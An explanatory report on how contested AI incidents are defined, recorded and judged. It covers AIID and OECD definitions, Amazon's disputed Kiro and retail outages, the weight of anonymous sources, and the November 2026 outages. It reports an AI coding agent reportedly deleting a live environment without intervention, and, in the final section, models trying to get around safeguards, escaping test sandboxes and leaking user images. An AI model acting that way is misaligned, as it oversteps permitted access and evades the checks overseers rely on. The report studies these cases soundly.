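# Standards of Evidence for Contested AI Incidents: How They Are Reported, Recorded and Counted

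## What is a contested AI incident, and who keeps the records?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or a lawyer's brief citing cases a chatbot made up. An incident is contested when a party with knowledge of it disputes the event itself, the AI system's part in it, the cause, the harm or the responsibility. Some incidents are easy to establish because a judge has ruled on the brief or a bystander filmed the car. Others become public through unnamed employees or a leaked document, and the company then confirms part of the story and denies the rest.

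Several organisations record AI incidents in public databases, which journalists, researchers and governments use to describe how often AI does damage. The organisations do not all define "incident" the same way.

### Two definitions

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a non-profit archive. Its lead editor and its founder, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is "implicated". Editors decide whether a system is implicated with a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If so, they exclude the event. Calling a system implicated does not assign blame. Atherton and McGregor warn that the system need not be the sole cause, and that the word does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect.

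The guide counts an event as near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, and something outside the system stopped it. It is near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard has worked as intended.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its own definition in May 2024. Under the wording in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm of one of four kinds:

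- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. The AIID's nearest term is "issue", which covers a danger or weakness that nobody has yet linked to a harmful event.

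For contested cases, the most important difference between the two definitions is that the AIID's requires only "alleged" harm. A disputed event can therefore enter the database as a full incident, with the doubt expressed in the entry's wording. The OECD's definition requires that harm actually occurred, but the difference in practice is smaller than the definitions suggest because the OECD finds its incidents in news articles and does not verify them.

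A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, would be a hazard under the OECD's wording, but the AIID files it as an incident. The OECD's software does not apply this distinction strictly. In November 2026 it processed a story from Kastoria, Greece, where scammers imitated the voice of an elderly couple's daughter. The mother noticed inconsistencies and locked the scammer in a room, and the couple lost no money. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still lists the case as an incident, on the ground that attempted harm is enough.

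The OECD's hazard category also covers more than the AIID aims to collect. When the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency warned that AI might eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, the OECD monitor logged the warning as a hazard. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to presume that forecasts without an event do not belong in the database.

A report is a single source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a company statement. A record is a database's entry for an event, which editors or software write from one or more reports. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), each record has a number, and a later article or lawsuit about the same event is normally added to the existing record. Ten articles about one outage should therefore produce ten reports and one record, though all ten may rely on one person's account.

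### Who keeps the records

American aviation law requires the industry to report accidents and incidents to a federal agency. AI had no comparable rule when the first incident databases began, so their founders relied on press reports. The companies that run AI systems know far more about their failures. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that they seldom share this knowledge because a written account of harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would demand in a lawsuit. As a result, outsiders keep nearly all the public records, and they often have to write about events that the company involved understands best but has a reason not to discuss.

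McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and it opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor later co-founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs it today. People were already keeping lists of AI failures on Google Docs and GitHub, but the database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), criticised these as hard to search, incomplete and shaped by individual viewpoints. To collect the first batch of incidents, a research assistant took links from two existing lists, ran Google searches on their key words and read the promising results on the first three pages. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents", not all the incidents known in the industry.

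Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors review it. Atherton does much of the work. The AIID credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. In November 2026, the highest incident number on the AIID's front page was 1814. This is an upper bound on the number of records, because editors retire duplicates without reusing their numbers.

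The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software for work that editors do at the AIID. An OECD expert group started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It used older machine-learning methods until November 2024, when the OECD introduced the current one. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then article by article. If the articles in a group receive different labels, the group gets the most common one. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles.

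The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards AIM adds each day, around 10 and around 30. The monitor's counter supports the higher figure. It rose from about 18,935 when the newest entries were dated 10 November 2026 to about 19,051 when they were dated 14 November, or about 29 a day. Both totals include events that could have caused harm as well as events that did. AIM also collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. This is a problem for contested incidents, because a company's detailed rebuttal can take weeks.

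Charlie Pownall founded the AIAAIC Repository in 2019, as Jeremy Singer-Vine notes in beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, whose title spells out the acronym. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue page, it started that June as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and has since become an open public-interest resource. Members of the public can submit cases for review, and the organisers are especially interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies that secrecy helped to create. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, report that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. They also object that it is too broad. It includes entries on smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft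 data centre, which Agarwal and Nene would not call AI incidents because no AI system's behaviour caused either problem. Including them is easier to defend in a repository that also covers controversies.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents by risk, cause and severity of harm, based on the AIID's reports. Simon Mylius developed it while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented it as a proof of concept in April 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative now runs it. The tracker covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page, where the team asks readers to treat the trends as indicative until it has completed a systematic validation. Because every case comes from the AIID, a trend that appears in both sources has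 not been independently confirmed.

### What exactly is in dispute?

A claim about an AI incident combines five claims that can each be true or false independently, so saying "the company disputes the incident" is vague.

1. **The event happened.** There was an outage, an arrest or a payment of the kind the report describes.
2. **An AI system was involved.** This can be uncertain even when the event is beyond doubt. In a list of new AIID records, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, includes a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system was reportedly implicated.
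3. **The system helped to cause the outcome.** In November 2026 Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot services failed for more than 12 hours. Microsoft denied that AI was the cause. The OECD monitor still lists the failure as an AI incident, because Copilot, an AI assistant, was among the services that went down. If Microsoft is right, the AIID's but-for test would give the opposite answer.
4. **Harm followed.** Anthropic's Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor, who later got the files back. The OECD monitor counts this as harm, though a reader could reasonably call it a scare.
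5. **A named party was responsible.** San Diego police arrested a man after a witness picked him out and a number-plate camera run by the company Flock produced a match. His lawyer says he was five miles from the crime, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Even if everyone agreed that the camera contributed to a wrongful arrest, they could still argue over whether to blame Flock, the police or both.

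The order matters, since a system cannot have caused an outcome it had no part in. Doubt also accumulates, because the probability that the whole claim is true is the probability of the first element multiplied by the probability of each later one given those before it. If a reader is 90 per cent confident at each of the five steps, the probability of the full claim is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, which is not much better than a coin toss.

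In an invented example, a supermarket chain uses an AI system to order milk. One Monday, 40 shops receive ten times their usual delivery and throw most of it away. A newspaper, citing two employees, reports that the AI system went wrong. The chain agrees that the system placed the orders, that the milk arrived and that £60,000 worth was thrown away, and it accepts responsibility for the waste. It disputes only the cause, saying that a member of staff typed an extra zero into the sales figures and that any ordering software would have done the same.

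This is a partial denial, because the chain disputes the third element but accepts the other four. A headline such as "Supermarket denies AI blunder" would make many readers think the whole story was in doubt. An investigator would know to check the sales figures and the system's log, which could settle the one open question. The employees may be honest but wrong about it if they saw only the milk and the system's name on the order.

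### How much evidence is enough?

A standard of evidence is the amount of support a claim needs before someone may act on it. In English-speaking countries, for example, a civil claim generally succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts require stronger proof for a conviction, even when the facts are the same, because a mistaken conviction does more damage than a mistaken award of money.

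Let *a* be the loss from acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and *b* the loss from ignoring one that turns out to be true. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *a* from acting on it and *p* × *b* from ignoring it. Acting is therefore better when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). This threshold is 20 per cent if ignoring a true claim is four times as bad as acting on a false one, and 90 per cent if acting on a false claim is nine times as bad as ignoring a true one. Nobody can measure these losses precisely for an AI incident, but their rough sizes explain a good deal about how different institutions behave.

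Opening a record carries little risk, because an editor can word it as an allegation and revise it later. If nobody records an event, engineers may lose the chance to learn from it. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask for at least one source that supports the essential event. Publishing a story carries more risk, because it can harm a named person or firm and a correction seldom reaches everyone who read the original. A reporter can lower that risk by attributing the claim and printing the denial. The case for a high threshold of evidence is strongest for penalties, because they take money or liberty from someone.

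The uses also require different elements. A regulator who wants to fine a company has to establish all five, including responsibility. An engineer who wants to avoid repeating a failure needs to know how the system contributed, but doesn't need to establish who was responsible.

When counting a trend, a statistician can tolerate some false records if their share stays steady from year to year, but even perfectly accurate records will mislead if the effort that went into collecting them changed. Atherton reports that the 148 records the AIID added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo, which exists partly because Atherton looked for older local coverage there. The cluster is therefore weak evidence of whether AI harms are more common in Kosovo than elsewhere.

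The choice of what to count can reverse the direction of a trend. Booth (2026) reported in *Time*, using AIID figures, that AI incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD says on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. These can both be true, since news about AI may have grown faster than news about its failures. Neither gives the number of harmful events per hour of AI use, which would be a better guide to the safety of these systems.

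## What was established about the Amazon outages linked to AI tools?

In February and March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had contributed to failures at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and software over the internet, and at Amazon's online shop. Amazon published a rebuttal each time, under titles beginning "Correcting the Financial Times report". But it accepted much of what the newspaper had printed, and in places the two sides were answering different questions.

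### The Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

Kiro, which Amazon launched in July 2025, is an AI coding agent, meaning that it can take actions on a computer system by itself as well as suggest code for a programmer to accept or reject. The *Financial Times* article *Amazon service was taken down by AI coding bot* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) cited four people familiar with what happened when AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. They said Kiro had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings that a program needs to run. Cost Explorer, a service that shows AWS customers what they are spending, then failed for 13 hours.

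AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Amazon was also pressing its staff to use such tools, and wanted 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

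The original article included Amazon's defence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error, not AI error" and calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a later statement that PC Gamer reproduced, Amazon wrote "user (AWS employee) error", making clear that the user was one of its own staff.

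On 20 February Amazon repeated this defence in a blog post and played down the damage. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It had since made peer review mandatory for access to the live systems that customers use.

Amazon did not say how long "brief" was, so the figure of 13 hours rests on the newspaper's sources. The company's "one of 39" is also a generous description of the outage's extent. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of two in mainland China, and the smaller total matters more to a customer with accounts only there. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS bills, says that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's mainland China operation, but he does not give a source.

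### Was there another outage at AWS?

Several Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* that an AI tool had been at the centre of another disruption in recent months. They linked it to Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant from the company. Amazon has given three answers about this event:

- It told the newspaper that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".
- In its blog post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".
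- After GeekWire, a technology news site, pointed out the apparent conflict, an AWS spokesperson said the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon and not within AWS.

These answers are logically consistent. An event outside AWS might well leave every customer-facing AWS service untouched, and a claim that it had affected AWS would then be false. But each of the first two answers is misleading when read alone. A reader of the original reply would assume that something internal at AWS had failed, since there was little other reason to specify "customer facing". A reader of the blog post might conclude that nothing had happened at all. Amazon denied only that the event happened within AWS, and none of the three answers settles whether Amazon Q Developer played a part.

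It is also unclear whether both outages happened at AWS. In its statement to The Decoder, AWS described one event but said it had added safeguards "following these events", though the plural may be a slip. The senior employee who said "we've already seen at least two production outages" worked at AWS but could have meant Amazon as a whole. In March the newspaper repeated that AWS had suffered at least two such incidents. It printed Amazon's original reply beside the claim but left out Amazon's later denial, which used the words "entirely false".

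Other outlets added mistakes that neither side had made. An update to Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?* wrongly attributed to the newspaper a claim that Kiro had caused two outages in December. The OECD's software-generated record, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed them.

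### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details. More than 22,000 users reported a problem to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon blamed a "software code deployment", which could describe code written by a person or by an AI system. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the site in one week.

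The evidence for AI's part in these failures came from inside Amazon. On 10 March the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, and a briefing note for that day's operations meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the faults had spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Because the note is Amazon's own assessment, it is better evidence of the company's view than an outsider's summary would be. However, it did not identify the incidents, so the assessment is hard to check against any particular outage.

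Someone then removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg credits this finding to the *Financial Times*, which had viewed both versions. The deletion has at least two plausible explanations. An editor may have checked the incidents and found the link to AI wrong or exaggerated, or a manager may have wanted to keep an accurate but embarrassing sentence from a large audience. Comparing the two versions cannot show which explanation is right, and Amazon's blog post does not mention the change.

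In that post, from 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

The post and the leaked note conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who types in a change on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. The two documents also cover different periods. Roytburg dates the pattern in the note back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon was counting outages from a single week. There could have been one AI-related incident that week and a trend of such incidents over the preceding months.

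Amazon's account of the wiki incident is harder to accept. The company said "the cause was unrelated to AI" and then explained that an engineer had acted on an AI tool's bad advice. It appears to be arguing that the important fault lay in systems that let one team's error spread too far. That would explain the size of the outage, but not why the engineer made the error.

Amazon also did not say that the wiki incident was the six-hour failure. According to the headline on Roytburg's article, however, the bad advice crashed the website. The Deep View, a newsletter, went further and wrote that outages connected to AI-generated code had led to "millions of lost orders" for Amazon. The leaked wording does not support that, because it refers to changes made with AI's assistance and does not identify who or what wrote the code.

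### What did the *Financial Times* correct?

Amazon complained that other outlets had repeated false claims "even after the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions". Amazon did not say which assertions were corrected, and no other description of the correction is available.

Two copies of the article describe the approval requirement differently. In the text that readers pasted into Hacker News, a discussion forum, junior and mid-level engineers "will now require" a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. A copy that circulated by email omits "will now" and attributes the requirement to Treadwell's briefing note. The emailed copy is probably the later one, since it no longer presents the rule as new, and Amazon denied having introduced any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. Neither copy carries a correction notice, so it is unclear whether this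 is the change Amazon meant.

The revised sentence did not end the disagreement. Amazon told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. But Treadwell had written that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop, according to CNBC, which Roytburg cites. Both statements could be true if the extra checks apply to all code, whether or not AI helped write it.

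Amazon's main complaint was that the newspaper had suggested AI-written code caused several outages. Neither copy of the report states this outright. Both refer to "AI coding tools" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", although Quinn, like Amazon, took the report to be about AI-written code.

### Who claims what?

In the table below, "unanswered" means Amazon has neither accepted nor denied the claim in public. "Unsupported" means nobody has offered public evidence for the claim.

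| Claim | Who asserts it, and on what basis | Who disputes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer failed in December 2025 | Four people who spoke to the *Financial Times*; Amazon | Nobody | Agreed |
| The failure lasted 13 hours | The same four people | Amazon calls it "brief" but gives no duration | Unanswered |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | The same four people | Nobody directly | Unanswered |
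| AI caused the December outage | The newspaper's headline, based on its sources | Amazon, which blames access controls | Disputed |
| AWS had another outage involving an AI tool | Several Amazon employees | Amazon, which says the event was outside AWS | Event agreed, location disputed, AI's part unanswered |
| AI tools do not make mistakes more common | Amazon implies it, saying it has seen no evidence that they do | Some employees, who distrust the tools | Unsupported, as Amazon gave no figures |
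| AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend of retail incidents | Amazon's briefing note, which the Financial Times saw | Amazon, which counts one AI-related incident in the week it reviewed | Disputed |
| Someone deleted that wording before the meeting | The newspaper, which viewed both versions | Nobody publicly | Unanswered |
| An engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool | Amazon | Nobody | Agreed |
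| AI-written code caused the retail outages | The Deep View | Amazon | Unsupported |
| Junior engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes | The briefing note, according to the newspaper | Amazon | Disputed |

For the Cost Explorer outage, four of the five elements of an incident claim are fairly clear, and only the cause remains unresolved. Both sides accept that the service failed, that an AI tool was involved and that there was some harm, though a spending dashboard is a minor service and nobody has reported lost data or money. Amazon is responsible on either account, because it employed the engineer, set the permissions and built the tool.

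Amazon had a commercial reason to contest the cause, even though it could not pass the blame to anyone else. It sells Kiro to AWS customers, as GeekWire notes, and a mistake by Kiro might put off buyers rather than just embarrass one team, as an engineer's mistake would.

The retail case is less settled. The outages happened and the six-hour failure harmed customers, but Amazon accepts AI involvement in only one incident and has not said how much damage that one did. It denies that AI caused even that incident, but admits that its own systems let the error spread. The claim that "AI took down Amazon's shop" therefore attributes an agreed harm to AI, though nobody has publicly connected the two.

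### What does "caused by AI" mean when a person gave the permission?

If the newspaper's sources are right about the December outage, the engineer's account had permission to delete a live environment, and Kiro chose to delete it. The outage would probably not have happened if either condition had been missing. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about which condition to call the cause.

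Amazon's case is strongest as an argument about prevention. The Stack quotes Amazon calling the episode "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Companies limit what each account can do because both software and people make mistakes. If the engineer's role had been set up correctly, a bad decision by Kiro would have done no damage. As it was, a mistyped command or a faulty script could have done the same damage as Kiro. Replacing Kiro with another tool would have left the excessive permissions in place, while tightening them would protect the system from mistakes by any tool or engineer.

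The case for blaming the AI starts with what the agent did with its access. Its permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why it happened. A conventional script deletes an environment because somebody wrote an instruction to do so, whereas Kiro, by the sources' account, was asked to make certain changes and chose deletion as the way to make them. Even if any tool could cause the same failure, as Amazon argues, another tool or a competent engineer might not have. AWS had also chosen to give its agents an engineer's full permissions without a second approval, so the agent's judgement mattered far more. Quinn adds that Amazon had pushed staff to adopt AI while laying off thousands of the people who would have to supervise it.

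The Decoder argues that adding peer review only afterwards "sits uneasily" with Amazon's explanation. This objection is weak, since a second reviewer is a sensible remedy for human error too. The Stack makes the better objection that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the review covers access by an agent.

Under the AI Incident Database's but-for test, Kiro was implicated in the December outage if the sources described its decision accurately, even if Amazon is right about the permissions. The wiki incident is harder to classify. An engineer who read the outdated page directly might have made the same mistake, in which case the AI tool only relayed outdated information. But the engineer might also have noticed the page's age, which might not have been visible in the tool's answer.

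Amazon has said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but not whether it did so in December. Knowing this would narrow the disagreement over the outage. If the engineer saw a request to delete a live environment and approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If the agent went ahead without asking, as the senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests it did, its choice matters much more. Amazon's internal postmortem, its written review of what went wrong, may well answer the question, but AWS publishes only about one full postmortem a year, by The Stack's count.

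## How much does an anonymous source prove?

The claim that Kiro chose to delete a live environment comes from four people whom the *Financial Times* did not name. Readers cannot question them and must rely on the newspaper's description of them and on the checks it makes before printing such a claim.

The word "anonymous" is slightly misleading, because the journalist usually knows who the source is. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* reserves "truly anonymous" for people who refuse to identify themselves even to the reporter, such as callers with a tip. It advises journalists to use these tips only as a starting point for finding sources they trust.

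### What do newsrooms require?

*The New York Times* requires unnamed sources to have direct knowledge of the information, according to a summary by Clark Hoyt, then its public editor, which Gruber (2009) quotes. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, grants anonymity only for "vital information" that it cannot get another way, and not for opinion or speculation, according to the rule reproduced by Poynter, a journalism institute. Under either policy, a reporter could quote an unnamed engineer who watched an AI agent delete a server, but not a colleague's guess about why the agent did it.

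Reporters cannot grant anonymity on their own. At the *Times*, at least one editor must know who the source is. In March 2016 the newspaper added a stricter rule for stories whose main news element depends entirely on unnamed sources. Under the memo in Poynter (2016), department heads had to take each such story to one of three top editors before publication and be ready to identify the source. AP also requires a senior editor's approval.

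Newsrooms are less exact about how many sources they need. Reuters' *Standards & Values* says that two or more sources are better than one, and allows a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases. The BBC's internal guide, *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, has a basic rule of two independent sources. But by sources it mostly means news agencies and local reporters, and one BBC correspondent is enough. Two agencies could be quoting the same official, so a story can meet this rule and still depend on one person. The Canadian Journalism Foundation found that several major newsrooms' codes were imprecise about the two-source rule.

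Most of these organisations also want the reader to know something about the source. The Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* asks for the most specific description possible and, where relevant, the source's motive for talking. Reuters tells reporters to weigh a source's track record, position and motive themselves, and to be explicit about what they don't know. The BBC (2009) advises journalists who rely on a single source to state what it is.

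The person or company being criticised normally gets a chance to reply. Reuters asks its journalists to talk to all sides of a dispute, and the San Francisco Chronicle requires reporters to seek a response from anyone an unnamed source criticises. One British editor told Press Gazette that their newspaper prints the response even when it is "no comment". The *Financial Times* printed Amazon's defence in its Kiro article.

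### People "familiar with the matter" and documents

A person "familiar with the matter" may have made the decision, sat in the meeting or heard about it from someone else. Readers can tell from the phrase that the newsroom thinks the source knows something, but not how the source knows it. The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* advises readers to trust a source more when the description is detailed, and to check whether the article explains why the source needed anonymity.

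A document that the reporter has seen removes some of the doubt, because its wording doesn't depend on anyone's memory and the company can say whether it is genuine. A source summarising Amazon's briefing note from memory might easily have turned "Gen-AI assisted changes" into "AI-written code".

Even a genuine leaked document proves only that somebody wrote those words. The author may have been mistaken or may have copied the claim from someone else, and the person who leaked the document may have held back a page that changes its meaning. AP therefore requires reporters to explain, as far as possible, how they obtained a leaked document on which a story depends. If the reporter has only heard a source describe the document, the evidence is weaker, because it also depends on the source's accuracy and honesty.

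### How much should each source change a reader's mind?

Probability theory gives a rule for combining an initial view with new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely the claim seemed before the source spoke, and the posterior odds describe how likely it seems afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. A source with a ratio of 1 gives no information, because they are equally likely to make the claim either way.

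In a hypothetical case, a reader thinks the odds that an AI tool caused an outage are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Four employees then tell a newspaper that it did. Each would have a 60 per cent chance of saying so if it were true and a 20 per cent chance if it were false, so each statement has a likelihood ratio of 3.

If the four know what happened independently of one another, the reader can multiply the ratios. Three to the fourth power is 81, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 81 to 4, or about 95 per cent. But if none of them saw the outage and all four read the same memo, the reader should count the ratio of 3 only once, which gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. The newspaper can still truthfully write "four people familiar with the matter" in that case. The extra three people make it more certain that the memo exists, but not that it is right.

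Most real cases fall between these extremes. If the first employee's account has a ratio of 3 but each later one has a ratio of only 1.5, because the employees discussed the outage before talking to the reporter, the result is about 72 per cent. The result for the four people who described the Kiro outage could be anywhere in this range.

How the reporter found the sources matters too. At a company with thousands of engineers, a determined reporter could probably find four who blame an unpopular tool whether or not it was at fault. If that lowers each source's likelihood ratio to 1.2, four independent sources raise the probability only from 20 to about 34 per cent.

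Nobody has measured how often unnamed sources are right about AI incidents, so a reader cannot calculate a real percentage for Kiro. The formula does explain the reasons for the newsroom rules. A source with direct knowledge is less likely to be mistaken, and a source with a grudge is more likely to lie. A second source is valuable to the extent that they learned of the event independently of the first.

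### The November outages

In the week from 12 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. On 18 November Jeff Stein reported in *The Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had both told members of Congress that rushed patches (software updates that close security gaps) had overwhelmed the systems, and that AI models had found the flaws that needed patching. His report relied on three people familiar with the private talks, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

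These sources may have had direct knowledge of the conversations, but there is no sign that they had direct knowledge of the outages. An engineer might have told an executive, who told a member of Congress, whose aide told Stein. The agreement of three people about the conversations is fairly good evidence that somebody gave Congress this explanation, but much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct, particularly if all three heard it at one briefing.

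Two days earlier, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had already blamed AI in an interview on Fox News. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the theory came from a contact in the technology industry whom Mullin would not name. Mullin's name made the claim look like on-the-record evidence, but he was repeating an unnamed person's speculation. AP would not have granted the contact anonymity for it. In the same interview, Mullin also called the failures "all individually unrelated".

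Later accounts have weakened the patching explanation most for the grounded flights. On 30 November L3Harris (2026), the contractor that maintains the air traffic network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It said that a recent switch from copper to fibre cable had made the problem worse, and that a flood of messages then overwhelmed the network. The next day Bryan Bedford, who heads the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was the "bad installation" of a router, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford traced the trouble back to 21 October, when an L3Harris technician tried to install new equipment in Arkansas.

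"Bad installation" reflects worse on the contractor than "incompatibility", but neither account involves AI or a security patch. The claim that AI-driven patching grounded the flights is therefore very probably false.

Microsoft's explanation is also a poor match. According to *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026), the company traced its outage to a Windows defect that was several months old and to failures during recovery. A patch may have introduced the defect, but that would be different from a rush of patches in November.

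Patching could still have caused the outages at JPMorgan and the NSA. The bank's spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). Lichtenberg adds that an FBI official traced the failure to a software release from earlier that day. The NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance", according to an extract from the *Sun* in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). A security patch is a kind of software release, installing one is a kind of maintenance, and neither explanation includes the purpose of the change.

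Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the *Sun*'s main claim misleading on the ground that official explanations contradicted it. This goes too far, because a public statement about a software bug cannot contradict a claim about what bankers told Congress in private. The bank's statement does not clearly contradict the claim about the cause either.

Independent evidence also showed that patching had become a bigger burden. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which Stanciuc cites. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) called emergency patching a major cause of some outages. This evidence raises the prior odds that a patch caused any given failure, but it doesn't show which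 failures patches caused. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, publicly made a similar argument about AI and vulnerabilities. He may have attended the same briefings that the *Sun*'s sources described, so readers should hesitate to count him as a fourth witness.

Stanciuc told readers that her outlet had not verified the report. This is close to the advice in RTDNA's guide for broadcasters, *Using Confidential Sources*, to attribute another outlet's unnamed sources to that outlet and describe them clearly. Other retellings were less careful. *Futurism* ran its version under the headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), which turned a private explanation, reported secondhand, into a public admission, and a problem with installing patches into something AI did.

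### Tens of thousands of security incidents

On 26 September 2026, the news site Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The article attributes the number only to "sources" and does not give their employers or roles. That description could fit an engineer who had seen a company's internal log or a researcher who had heard an estimate at a conference.

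The bigger difficulty is that the number combines real-world events with internal tests, including tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. It also includes both successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, and Mills notes that most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Few of these would meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires harm.

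Some of the surrounding story was on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI had also disclosed specific incidents, such as its agents leaking 53 images from ChatGPT users. These statements make it more believable that the company was investigating a serious problem, but the article doesn't attribute the total to any named person at either company.

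The total is plausible on arithmetic alone. Anthropic had reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs when the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 700,000 such runs would produce about 10,500 attempts. Mills's sources said companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, though not all are designed to provoke an escape.

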